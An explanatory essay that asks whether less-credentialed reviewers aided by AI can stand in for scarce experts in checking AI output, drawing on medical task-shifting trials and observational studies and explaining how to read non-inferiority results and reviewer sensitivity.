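# Can Less-Credentialed Reviewers with AI Support Substitute for Scarce Experts?

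## Expert attention, task-shifting and AI-supported review

Task-shifting means moving a task from a more highly trained professional to one with less training. The term comes from health care, where nurses, clinical officers and community health workers have taken over work that doctors used to do, often because there were too few doctors. Some writers call it substitution, or task-sharing to stress that the doctor stays involved.

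AI systems have now created a similar shortage outside the clinic by producing diagnoses, contracts, research papers and software faster than qualified people can check them. One possible response is to give part of the checking to less-credentialed reviewers, who have some relevant training but less than an expert. They would work with an AI system and pass doubtful cases to experts. Nobody has much direct experience with this arrangement at scale, but medicine has about sixty years of experience with something close to it.

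### Where checking has fallen behind

arXiv is a free online repository where scientists post papers, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions for basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the numbers they face. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

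On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two papers a calendar month, with no more than three active at once, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. Moderators had previously decided for themselves when to limit an unusually prolific author. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement in the same article that a fairly small share of authors was taking a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with poor papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. The cap followed other restrictions, including a January rule that new authors need an endorsement from an established one.

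The biologist Prachee Avasthi objected the next day. Avasthi (2026) argued that because arXiv set the cap to fit its volunteers' available hours, those hours now determine how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much science people are doing. Even rejected papers count toward an author's limit of two. Avasthi's argument seems right as a description, since arXiv could not quickly find more people qualified to judge papers and itself calls the cap a stopgap while it works on better moderation tools.

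Software companies have the same problem and have mostly let the volume grow. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the same filing. Volume is a crude measure of work, since a model can write longer code than a person would for the same task. But someone still has to answer for all of the code, and engineers' reading speed has not kept up with its volume.

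Review was under strain well before that. When output per engineer had only tripled in a year, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described code review as a bottleneck and relayed customers' complaints that many proposed changes were skimmed rather than read carefully. The page announces a product for sale, so its account of the problem also serves as marketing. The product is a team of AI agents that look for bugs in each proposed change, try to filter out their own false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. With it, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve each change.

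In the same filing, according to Europa Press, Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than it can measure and evaluate them, and said it did not foresee being able to let Claude build its own successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Some economists argue more generally that once AI makes production cheap, verification becomes the scarce resource.

### How medicine came to shift tasks

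Task-shifting was practiced long before it had that name. Russia's feldshers, medical assistants with a few years of training, treated villagers in the nineteenth century, and China's "barefoot doctors" did so in the 1960s after a few months of instruction. In the United States, the two best-known modern roles, nurse practitioner and physician assistant, date from 1965. Loretta Ford and Henry Silver started the first nurse practitioner program at the University of Colorado, and Eugene Stead started the first physician assistant program at Duke University, with former Navy medical corpsmen as students. By then, several African countries had been training clinical officers for decades because few doctors would work in rural districts.

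The HIV epidemic turned these scattered arrangements into policy. By the mid-2000s the price of antiretroviral drugs had fallen sharply and donors were paying for them in bulk, but the countries that needed them most had very few people licensed to prescribe them. Malawi had about two doctors for every 100,000 people, roughly a hundredth of the American figure. The World Health Organization estimated in 2006 that 57 countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, had a combined shortage of 2.4 million doctors, nurses and midwives. HIV treatment is also lifelong, so each new patient permanently increased the number of visits.

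In 2008 the World Health Organization, the United Nations' AIDS program and the American government's AIDS relief program published guidelines on task-shifting. They cover shifting tasks from doctors to clinical officers, from clinical officers to nurses, from nurses to community health workers, and from health workers to patients trained to help others with the same disease. The 22 recommendations are more about the conditions for shifting tasks than about who may do which ones. These conditions include standardized training, certification, regular supervision, a referral system and pay.

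The policy was feasible because the organization had already reduced HIV treatment to a few standard drug combinations, with simple clinical signs for when to start, switch and refer. A nurse could follow that protocol for most patients and send the rest to a doctor. So the task nurses took over was not quite the same as the one specialists performed in rich countries. When a study finds that other workers did "the same task" equally well, that task may also have been redesigned first.

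"Less trained" covers an enormous range. The table gives typical figures, which vary by country.

| Group | Typical training | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, for comparison | United States: four years of college, four of medical school, three to seven of residency. Britain: five or six years of medical school, then at least five of supervised practice | The full range of diagnosis and treatment |
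| Nurse practitioner | A nursing qualification, usually a four-year degree, then two to four years of graduate study | Diagnosis, prescribing and follow-up, often in primary care |
| Physician assistant, long called physician associate in Britain | A first degree, then two years or slightly more | Examinations, diagnosis and treatment within a doctor's team |
| Clinical officer | Three or four years after secondary school, internship included | General outpatient and ward care in much of Africa; in some countries also surgery, such as caesarean sections |
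| Community health worker | A few weeks to about a year | Home visits, screening, simple treatments, referral |

An American nurse practitioner may have seven years of higher education, while an Indian village health worker starts with a few weeks of training. Evidence that nurse practitioners can replace family doctors in routine care is not evidence that village health workers can, so anyone who cites "the task-shifting literature" in favor of a new arrangement should specify which group they mean. The same applies to reviewers of AI work, who might be recent law graduates in one case and people with two weeks of training in another.

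### Doing a task, and checking an AI that does it

People who draw on this history tend to run together several different claims:

- A less-trained person can do the expert's task.
- A less-trained person can do the expert's task with AI support.
- A less-trained person can check an AI that does the expert's task.

Medical researchers have repeatedly tested, with real patients, whether less-credentialed workers can do a task unaided. Trials of AI support for nurses and clinical officers are newer and fewer. Anyone short of expert reviewers, whether at arXiv or Anthropic, needs to know whether less-credentialed people can check others' work, and the medical evidence on that is only indirect.

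Reviewing an AI's answer is different from treating a patient. A nurse examines the patient, asks questions, notices that he is sweating, and forms a judgment from those observations. A reviewer starts from a finished answer, often a fluent one, and may have no access to whatever the AI left out. If the AI is good, most of the answers the reviewer sees are sound, which makes it hard to stay alert. A strong model also avoids the mistakes that any trained person would spot, so those that remain may be the ones the reviewer isn't trained to catch.

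However, checking work is sometimes far easier than doing it. A student who could never have found a mathematical proof can run it through proof-checking software, and a clerk can confirm in a minute that a court case cited in a brief exists. A reviewer who can't correct a problem may still help by noticing it and escalating the case to someone who knows more. For example, a triage nurse can send a heart attack patient to the right room without being able to treat the heart attack.

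So how well someone does a task does not establish how well they can review an AI's work on it. A clinical officer who manages ordinary malaria well might approve an AI's misdiagnosis of a rare disease that looks like malaria. A careful reader with no medical training might catch the same AI giving two different doses on two pages. AI researchers use "sandwiching" experiments to study how often each happens. In these experiments, non-experts oversee a model more capable than they are, and experts score the result.

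AI support further complicates checking. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and Claude agents comment on it before a human approves it. If the reviewing model tends to miss the same problems as the writing model, their errors are correlated, and the AI review adds less than it seems to. The human may also rely too much on the AI review and neglect evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

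### How to read the numbers

Most studies of task-shifting compare how often bad outcomes occur under two kinds of care. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to one kind or the other at random, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. In an observational study, researchers don't assign the care, so one group may have been sicker from the start.

Suppose doctors treat 1,000 patients and 50 die, while clinical officers treat 1,000 similar patients and 60 die. The risk of death is 5% with the doctors and 6% with the clinical officers, a ratio of 1.20. The odds of death are the deaths divided by the survivors, which gives 50/950 (0.053) for the doctors and 60/940 (0.064) for the clinical officers. The odds ratio is the clinical officers' odds divided by the doctors' odds, or about 1.21. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value above 1 means more deaths with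 the clinical officers. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks when the outcome is rare, but exaggerates it when the outcome is common. If the risks were 50% and 60%, their ratio would still be 1.20 but the odds ratio would be 1.50.

Ten extra deaths in a thousand could easily be luck. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For these figures, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.82 to 1.78. It includes 1, so the study has found "no significant difference", but it also includes a 78% increase in the odds of death. Small studies with wide intervals are often presented as proof that two groups of clinicians perform equally well, when they show only that the researchers could not tell whether they do. The interval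 also accounts only for chance. If the doctors had taken the harder cases, the comparison would be biased, but the interval would be no wider.

To deal with wide intervals, researchers running a non-inferiority trial fix a margin before it starts. The margin is the largest loss they would accept in exchange for the cheaper or more available option. In the example, the difference is one extra death per hundred patients, with an interval from one fewer to three more. If the margin were two extra deaths per hundred, the trial would not have shown non-inferiority, because the interval extends beyond it. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.6 extra deaths per hundred. The clinical officers would then count as non-inferior, even though their patients would clearly die more often. Whether the result is good news depends on the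 margin, which is a judgment about what loss is tolerable, and on whether the patients would otherwise have seen a doctor or nobody.

Studies of checking need to measure both sensitivity, the share of flawed cases that a reviewer flags, and specificity, the share of sound cases that the reviewer lets through. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 AI answers, 50 of which are flawed, the reviewer will flag 40 of the flawed answers and miss 10. The reviewer will also flag 95 of the 950 sound answers, so most of the flags will be false alarms even though both percentages look high. Overall accuracy hides these errors, since someone who approved every answer without reading it would be right 95% of the time with a sensitivity of zero.

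Companies' figures often fit neither measure. According to Anthropic, engineers mark fewer than 1% of the code review tool's findings as incorrect. False alarms are therefore rare, but a tool that reported one obvious bug a year and missed all the others would score as well. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* gives a figure closer to sensitivity. Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. Skilled engineers had already missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain over human review alone, though the other two thirds would still have been missed.

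### Direct and indirect supervision

Under direct supervision, the expert sees the case or is present while the other person works. For example, a surgeon might stand across the table from a clinical officer, or a senior lawyer might read every AI-drafted contract after a junior has marked it up. Under indirect supervision, the expert can be reached, perhaps by telephone, or reviews records afterwards, such as one chart in ten at the end of the month.

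Supervision of either kind is only one part of the structure that connects a lower tier of reviewers to a higher one. The structure also includes the scope of work, the protocols, the triggers for escalation, the rules on who signs off and the audit of what the lower tier let through. Two clinics can both report that "nurses under physician supervision" run their service, even if the doctor sees every patient in one and visits every two weeks in the other. The first arrangement saves the doctor very little time, while the second can let a mistake reach a patient two weeks before any doctor hears of it.

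## Randomized trials of health workers doing doctors' tasks

Most randomized trials of task-shifting have replaced doctors with nurses. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting*, a Cochrane systematic review by Butler, Kirwan and colleagues published in February 2026, combined 82 such trials from hospital wards and outpatient clinics, with 28,041 participants. The nurses ranged from registered nurses to specialist nurses and advanced nurse practitioners, and they took over from junior or senior doctors in fields including cancer care, eye care and newborn care. Some worked on their own, some worked under a doctor, and some followed a protocol. Thirty-two of the trials took place in the United Kingdom, and only ten outside high-income countries.

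Cochrane's reviewers also grade how certain they are of each result. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and "low" means it may be substantially different.

| Outcome | Trials (participants) | Nurses compared with doctors (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 (8,239) | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.87 to 1.21) | Moderate |
| Patient safety events | 31 (14,437) | Risk ratio 0.92 (0.84 to 1.01) | Low |
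| Quality of life | 22 (5,246) | Difference of 0.10 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.23) | Moderate |
| Patients' confidence in managing their condition | 11 (3,022) | Difference of 0.01 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.09) | Moderate |
| Direct costs | 36 (15,230) | Lower with nurses in 17 trials, higher in 9 | Low |

The figures for deaths are reassuring but don't rule out harm. If 50 per 1,000 of the doctors' patients died, the interval would correspond to about 44 to 60 deaths per 1,000 of the nurses' patients. A non-inferiority trial with a margin of 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients would narrowly fail on those numbers.

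Another 36 trials measured clinical outcomes, such as blood sugar in diabetes, that were too varied to combine. Most showed little or no difference between nurses and doctors. Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse* found low-certainty evidence that nurses do slightly better with diabetes, eczema, and physical and psychological function. Doctors did slightly better in a few sexual health and abortion follow-up services. Where nurses cost more, it was because they had longer consultations and made more referrals and prescriptions.

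Extra attention may explain some of the nurses' good results. In a Cochrane news release, *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care*, Michelle Butler pointed out that some patients had earlier or more frequent appointments with nurses, or extra education about their illness. If patients in such a trial do as well with nurses as with doctors, the nurses may be as good as the doctors, or they may be somewhat worse but have more time.

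The reviewers also compared results by the nurses' grade, training and level of responsibility. Patients had fewer safety events when specialist nurses treated them, but deaths, clinical outcomes and quality of life did not differ by grade. No outcome differed by extra training or level of responsibility. These results are weak evidence about how much training and supervision a lower tier of reviewers needs, because the original researchers randomly assigned patients to nurses or doctors but did not randomly assign nurses to different amounts of training or independence. Registered nurses received extra training in more of the trials than specialist nurses did, presumably because they needed it more. Hospitals probably also gave the most independence to nurses who could handle it. If training and independence were matched to nurses' abilities in this way, the subgroups would have similar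 results even if training and supervision mattered a great deal.

Butler and colleagues judged 34% of the trials to be at low risk of bias and had some concerns about 46%, which leaves about a fifth at high risk.

### Nurses in primary care

Family practice has a smaller set of trials with similar results. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier Cochrane review, included 18 trials, all but one in high-income countries. Compared with doctors' patients, nurses' patients probably had similar or better health and were probably more satisfied. Nurses probably spent longer with each patient, but they ordered about as many tests and wrote about as many prescriptions as doctors did. The effect on costs was uncertain. Oxford Health's *What is the impact when nurses substitute for GPs*, a summary for British health staff, rates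 the evidence as low to moderate certainty. The nurses' level of training was often unclear and sometimes varied within a single trial, so it is hard to know which nurses the result applies to.

*The impact of physician–nurse task shifting in primary care* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 12 trials with 22,617 patients and looked only at how diseases progressed. Of 25 results, 21 showed no significant difference between nurses and doctors, and the other four favored the nurses. The nurses followed guidelines or structured protocols in ten of the trials and had support from doctors in 11.

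Several of the trials were weak. None blinded the patients or the clinicians, and eight lost at least a fifth of their patients before the end. The trials that favored nurses were among the weaker ones. In one, 7.1% of the nurses' heart patients reported worsening chest pain after a year, compared with 10.8% of the doctors', but the difference had disappeared after four years. More than two thirds of all the patients came from a single South African trial, whose two halves are counted separately among the 12.

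### HIV treatment, talking therapy and hernia repair

That South African trial, STRETCH, tested whether nurses could prescribe antiretroviral drugs for HIV. Under the old system in Free State province, nurses prepared patients for treatment, but only doctors could start it or renew the prescription, and many patients died while they waited. Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses*, randomly assigned 16 clinics to the new system and 15 to the old one. Prescribing nurses in the 16 clinics had at least four training sessions and a guideline with step-by-step algorithms, and 103 of them gained authority to prescribe standard drug combinations. They had to refer patients to a doctor if they did not meet set criteria. Only doctors could tailor a combination or prescribe the second-line drugs that patients need when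 the first ones fail.

The researchers followed two groups of patients. In one group, 6,231 patients had already been on treatment for at least six months, and the researchers tested whether nurses could keep the virus suppressed as well as doctors did. They decided beforehand to accept a difference of less than six percentage points. A year later, 71% of patients in the nurse clinics had a suppressed virus, compared with 70% in the other clinics. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points worse to 4.6 points better for the nurse clinics, well within the limit. An earlier Ugandan trial of the same kind had allowed nine points.

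The other 9,252 patients had not yet started treatment. The researchers hoped that nurses would save lives by getting these patients onto the drugs sooner, but death rates did not differ significantly. During the 12 to 18 months of follow-up, 18.5% of these patients at the nurse clinics died, compared with 19.3% at the other clinics. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.94, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.15. Chen and Alam (2019) reanalyzed the data in *STRETCHing HIV treatment* and confirmed both main results.

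We can learn little about nurses as prescribers from the result for deaths, because both groups of clinics relied on a mixture of nurses and doctors. Doctors still started 74% of the treatments in the nurse clinics. Many nurses hesitated to start treatment as long as they could refer the patient instead. The province also ran out of money for the drugs and started no new patients on them for three months. By the middle of the trial, 73% of the comparison clinics had a doctor on site to start treatment, compared with 44% of the nurse clinics.

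STRETCH also provides rare evidence on escalation. Only a doctor could switch a patient to a different drug combination, so a nurse first had to notice that something was wrong. Sixty-one patients in the nurse clinics switched, compared with 27 in the others. Earlier tests had found detectable virus in 77% of those who switched in the nurse clinics and 74% in the others. The nurse clinics therefore escalated more patients, apparently without escalating a larger share needlessly. Nobody measured how many patients should have switched but did not, so the nurses' sensitivity is unknown.

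Another South African trial, CIPRA-SA, tested a narrower shift of work from doctors to nurses. Doctors chose and prescribed the first treatment for all 812 patients, and either nurses or doctors then monitored them, according to NEJM Clinician. HealthDay reported that treatment failed in 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors', and that 10 of the nurses' patients and 11 of the doctors' died. The researchers still judged nurse monitoring non-inferior.

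The SUMMIT trial, reported in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers in the United States and Canada to therapy for depression from a specialist or a non-specialist, either online or in person. The therapy, behavioral activation, encourages patients to take up activities that matter to them. The trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, defines the specialists as psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience providing therapy. The non-specialists were nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care. They had 20 to 25 hours of instruction, according to the University of Toronto's *Nurses, midwives can deliver effective therapy to pregnant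 and postpartum individuals*, and then treated patients under supervision.

Patients in both groups began with an average score of nearly 16 on a 30-point scale of depressive symptoms, where lower is better. After three months the average was 9.27 with non-specialists and 8.91 with specialists. The difference was 0.36 points, and the upper end of its interval was 0.86, just inside the margin of 0.89. The margin was strict, since Singla and colleagues cite estimates that the smallest difference that matters to patients is at least 1.4 points, well above the upper end of the interval.

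The non-specialists also had regular, structured supervision, while the specialists could ask for advice when they wanted it. The non-specialists followed the treatment manual more closely than the specialists did. Singla and colleagues attribute this partly to the supervision and partly to inexperience, since the non-specialists had no habits of their own to fall back on. SUMMIT is therefore good evidence for supervised beginners with a manual, but it did not test beginners working alone.

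*Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors in Sierra Leone with associate clinicians, whose education falls between a nurse's and a doctor's. The associate clinicians had spent longer learning to operate. They had three years of training in community health, at least two years of work and then a three-year surgical program, while the doctors had finished medical school and a two-year internship with some basic surgery. Everyone took a short course in repairing groin hernias with mesh, and senior surgeons had to rate them at least 4 out of 5 before they could operate in the trial.

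The researchers randomly assigned 230 men to hernia repair by an associate clinician or a doctor, and one man then declined surgery. The researchers were willing to accept a recurrence rate up to five percentage points higher with associate clinicians than with doctors. Within a year, the hernia had come back in 1 of the 109 associate clinicians' patients who returned for examination (0.9%) and in 7 of the 102 doctors' patients who did (6.9%). The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 to 11.2 points in the associate clinicians' favor. *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) reports that after five years there were two recurrences among the associate clinicians' patients and eight among the doctors', a difference that just missed statistical significance.

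This is weak evidence that associate clinicians are the better surgeons. Only 11 of the 13 trainees passed the course, so at most 11 people performed the 229 operations. One or two poor operators among the doctors could account for most of the seven recurrences. The researchers' interval ignores this possibility because it treats every patient as independent. Still, the result suggests that a job title can be a poor guide to competence. The researchers suspected that medical school and internship in Sierra Leone prepare doctors poorly for operating alone. A reviewer of AI work with a modest degree and months of practice at finding one kind of error might likewise outperform a senior colleague who has never looked for it.

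### What the trials can miss

Researchers select patients before randomizing them. The hernia team screened 918 men for the training course and the trial together, and 531 did not meet the criteria. It accepted only reasonably healthy men with a first hernia that was not an emergency. In SUMMIT, recruiters approached 3,629 people, and 1,788 declined. Of those who took part, 61% would have preferred a specialist and 2% a non-specialist. Among patients assigned to in-person therapy, 39 of 145 with a non-specialist never attended a session, compared with 18 of 144 with a specialist. People with a stronger preference for specialists may have declined to join the trial.

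Researchers also choose which tasks to test, and they mostly choose ones that somebody already thinks are safe to shift, so an average across trials is an average across promising tasks. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors in Britain, raised a similar point on the day the Cochrane hospital review came out. Its president, Mumtaz Patel, argued that doctors' long training equips them to handle uncertainty, incomplete information and patients with several conditions at once (RCP, 2026). The college has an interest in the matter, but a nurse-led clinic for people who already have a diagnosis doesn't test those abilities much.

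Two British trials in the review by Martínez-González and colleagues came closer, because they covered same-day appointments for minor illness and other complaints, where patients arrive without a diagnosis. The review found no report that the nurses used protocols. Two weeks after the appointment, about as many of the nurses' patients as the doctors' patients felt the same or better. This is evidence against the idea that nurses can handle only patients a doctor has already sorted. But two weeks is far too short to reveal a missed cancer, the kind of mistake Patel's argument is about.

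Detecting rare harms would take much larger trials than anyone has run. Suppose a serious error harms one patient in 1,000 under doctors and two in 1,000 under nurses. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 47,000 is more than the number of participants in all 82 hospital trials combined. A small trial can also have no deaths by chance. In the Sierra Leone hernia trial, nobody died within 30 days of surgery, but a group of 115 patients would have no deaths about one time in twenty even if associate clinicians' true death rate were 2.6%. Observational studies, such as Chan and Chen's of American emergency departments, can include far more patients.

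Blinding is also difficult, because patients usually know whether a nurse or a doctor is treating them, and this can affect what they report about pain or mood. In the hernia trial, doctors who did not know who had operated examined each patient, which partly avoided the problem. A review of AI answers is easier to blind, because an expert can grade a decision without knowing who made it.

Non-inferiority trials aim to show that two options are about equal, so anything that hides a difference between the groups favors that conclusion, whereas it would make superiority harder to show. For example, if a nurse misjudges a case and a doctor corrects the mistake, the patient's recovery counts toward the nurses' result. That is fair if the hospital plans to keep the doctor available, but the trial has then tested nurses with doctors as backup, rather than nurses alone. A manager who reads "nurses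 are as good as doctors" and removes the backup would have no evidence about nurses working without it.

Many of these trials also lack an untreated group. In SUMMIT, depression scores fell by almost half with both kinds of therapist, but some depression lifts without treatment, and the two groups would also have had similar scores if neither therapy worked. Singla and colleagues relied on earlier trials to show that the therapy works, which is reasonable because leaving depressed mothers untreated would be hard to justify.

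The hernia trial had a generous margin. The team expected about 2% of repairs to fail and allowed five percentage points more, so they would have accepted a true failure rate approaching 7%, more than three times what they expected. Margins also add up across trials. If a hospital moved an operation from surgeons to general doctors and later from general doctors to associate clinicians, with a five-point margin each time, the failure rate could rise by nearly ten points even if both trials met their margins.

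The phrase "no difference" can mislead even when there is no margin. In Cochrane's news release, Butler said that nurse-led services are "just as safe and effective" for many patients. For safety events, the review concludes only that there may be little to no difference, with low certainty. The estimate favors the nurses, but it is neither evidence that their care is more dangerous nor proof that it is equally safe.

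In the countries with the fewest doctors, researchers have often compared less-trained workers with something other than a doctor. *Task Shifting for Non-Communicable Disease Management in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Joshi, Alim and colleagues, 2014) covers 22 studies of conditions such as high blood pressure, depression and cancer. Only seven were randomized, of which five compared the workers with usual care and two with health education. Such trials can help a health ministry by showing that a trained village worker is better than what people had before, but they don't establish that the worker matches a doctor.

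One of the seven trials shows that even when health workers catch a possible problem, the patient may not reach someone who can deal with it. Health workers in the Philippines examined women for breast lumps and referred those with a suspicious finding, about 2.5%, to a hospital. Of those referred, 42.4% refused further examination and the researchers could not trace another 22.5%.

### The argument from consistency

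Defenders of task-shifting can accept most of these objections and still argue that, although any one trial could have missed a real difference, dozens of trials should have shown more signs of it if less-trained workers were generally much worse. The hospital trials come from 20 countries and a dozen specialties, and results across the 19 that counted deaths varied no more than chance would produce. In primary care, none of the 25 results in the review by Martínez-González and colleagues favored doctors. Nurses, midwives and associate clinicians have also performed comparably at prescribing HIV drugs, giving therapy and repairing hernias.

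This consistency is a strong argument against a large average deficit in the kinds of work that researchers have tested. Not every bias favored the nurses, either. In STRETCH, the province sent extra doctors to the comparison clinics, which made the comparison harder for the nurses. But if nearly all the trials leave out the most complicated patients, keep a doctor within reach and end before rare harms appear, more trials like them would leave the same gaps. Similarly, a second checker helps less when its errors are correlated with the first checker's.

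Defenders also argue that many patients who see a nurse would otherwise have waited for a doctor or seen nobody. Among the STRETCH patients who had not yet started treatment, those who went on to receive the drugs had a 47% lower risk of death than those who did not, and the benefit was about the same in both groups of clinics. In SUMMIT, patients who attended at least one session scored about two points better than those who attended none, while the gap between specialists and non-specialists was about a third of a point. Neither comparison was randomized, and people who turn up for treatment differ from those who don't. Even so, the evidence for using a slightly worse clinician is strong when the alternative is no clinician. The same reasoning would favor less-credentialed reviewers for AI outputs that nobody now checks, but it is much weaker where they would replace an expert who is already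 reading the work.

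## Observational studies of task-shifting

Hospitals' routine records cover far more patients than any trial. They include the complicated patients whom trial researchers usually exclude, and some clinicians who work without a doctor's supervision. But one group of clinicians may have had sicker patients to begin with. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity, and it can bias the comparison in favor of either group.

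In American clinics, nurses' results often look better than they should because physicians tend to see patients with more complex problems. Morgan, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Factors Associated With Having a Physician, Nurse Practitioner, or Physician Assistant*, examined the records of 374,223 veterans with diabetes. Patients whose regular clinician was a physician had modestly more complex medical problems than those who regularly saw a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. But the bias can also make less-credentialed clinicians look worse. Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, found that when American states let nurse practitioners work independently, patients with several chronic conditions visit them more. In a remote African district, a clinical officer may be the only person who can operate, and may therefore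 get the emergencies that arrive late.

Researchers can adjust for age, diagnoses and anything else in the records, but a triage nurse may send a patient to the doctor because of a gray face that nobody records. Adjustment can even add bias. Ahn also found that diagnoses of common chronic diseases rose once nurse practitioners were independent. If nurse practitioners simply record more diagnoses than doctors do, their patients will look sicker on paper than they are, and adjusting for diagnoses will make the nurse practitioners' care look better than it is.

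### The duty roster as a substitute for random assignment

Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, avoided much of this problem. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to treat patients without a physician's supervision. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The clinicians were 1,348 physicians and 156 nurse practitioners.

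Emergency departments set their rosters months ahead, and patients don't know who is working when they fall ill. So two similar Tuesdays at the same hospital may differ only in whether a nurse practitioner or an extra doctor is on duty. Chan and Chen compared all the patients who came on days like these, regardless of who treated them. Each additional nurse practitioner on duty raised a patient's chance of seeing one by about 19 percentage points. To estimate the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner, they essentially divided the difference in patients' outcomes by that difference in chances. For example, if seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened a patient's stay by 18 minutes, the average stay of all the day's patients would rise by only about three minutes.

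Economists call this an instrumental variable design. It fails if days with more nurse practitioners differ in some other way that affects patients. Chan and Chen checked that patients were about equally ill on those days, that the doctors on duty were similar, and that differences in total staffing, patient numbers and waiting times did not explain the results.

The table shows how much the sorting of patients matters. The middle columns are simple averages, and the last column gives the roster-based estimates.

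| Outcome | Physicians' patients | Nurse practitioners' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 175 minutes | 120 minutes | 11% longer (18 minutes) |
| Cost of the visit | $978 | $813 | 7% higher ($66) |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.25 percentage points higher (20% of the average) |

Nurse practitioners look better on every simple average but worse on every roster-based estimate, and ordinary adjustment for patient characteristics would not have revealed the reversal. When Chan and Chen compared patients by who treated them, adjusting only for the hospital and the time of the visit, nurse practitioners' patients cost 30% less. When they also adjusted for everything they knew about the patients, the difference fell to 10%. In the roster-based estimate, nurse practitioners' patients cost about 7% more,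 whichever patient characteristics Chan and Chen included.

A preventable hospitalization is a hospital stay for a condition that good outpatient care can often keep from becoming so severe. Nurse practitioner care led to 2.5 extra preventable hospitalizations per 1,000 patients. The 30-day death rate did not differ significantly, with a confidence interval from 0.34 percentage points lower with nurse practitioners to 0.11 higher.

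These figures come from the December 2025 revision of the paper, which Chan and Chen published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026. The three main averages match those in news reports of the first draft, but the wording is more careful. In the original abstract, which appears in Stanford Health Policy's *Physicians or Nurse Practitioners*, they wrote that nurse practitioners "achieve worse patient outcomes". They now name the one outcome that was worse and add that the difference varies by patient.

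### Caution with hard cases, misses among easier ones

Nurse practitioners seem to have been less sure of their diagnoses than physicians were. They asked for consultations 11% more often, mostly from specialists outside the department, and ordered about 8% more CT scans and 7% more X-rays. They also prescribed cautiously. They gave fewer opioids, which can cause addiction when wrongly prescribed, and more antibiotics, without which a dangerous infection can go untreated. Even so, their patients were more likely than physicians' patients to come back with infections, and about as likely to develop opioid use disorder later.

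The extra spending grew with the difficulty of the case. Chan and Chen divided patients into four groups by how many other illnesses they had. Nurse practitioners raised the cost of a visit by 7% in the second-simplest group and by 12% in the most complex one. For the 5% of patients with the deadliest diagnoses, such as heart failure and acute kidney failure, nurse practitioners raised costs by 25% and hospital admissions by 26 percentage points, and stays were about twice as long. Estimates for single diagnoses are too imprecise to use, and the one for heart attacks is an impossible increase of 123 percentage points in admissions.

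Preventable hospitalizations followed the opposite pattern. With nurse practitioners, they were significantly higher among the less complex patients, about the same in the most complex quarter, and three percentage points lower among the most severe cases. Chan and Chen suggest that the additional care for very sick patients did some good. Part of the reversal may also come from their counting method. They counted only hospital stays that began after the patient had left the emergency department, so patients whom the nurse practitioner had already admitted were less likely to be counted later.

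According to Brooks (2023), in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, told its members that the first draft showed the gap in both cost and quality growing with patient complexity. In the current version, the cost gap grows with complexity, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations does not.

People often propose giving easy cases to less-trained staff and relying on them to escalate the hard ones. The nurse practitioners did call for help and admit patients when a case was plainly dangerous, but the measurable harm was among patients who looked fairly ordinary, where nothing prompted them to escalate. A reviewer of AI answers could likewise be good at escalating difficult questions and still approve a wrong answer to an easy-looking one.

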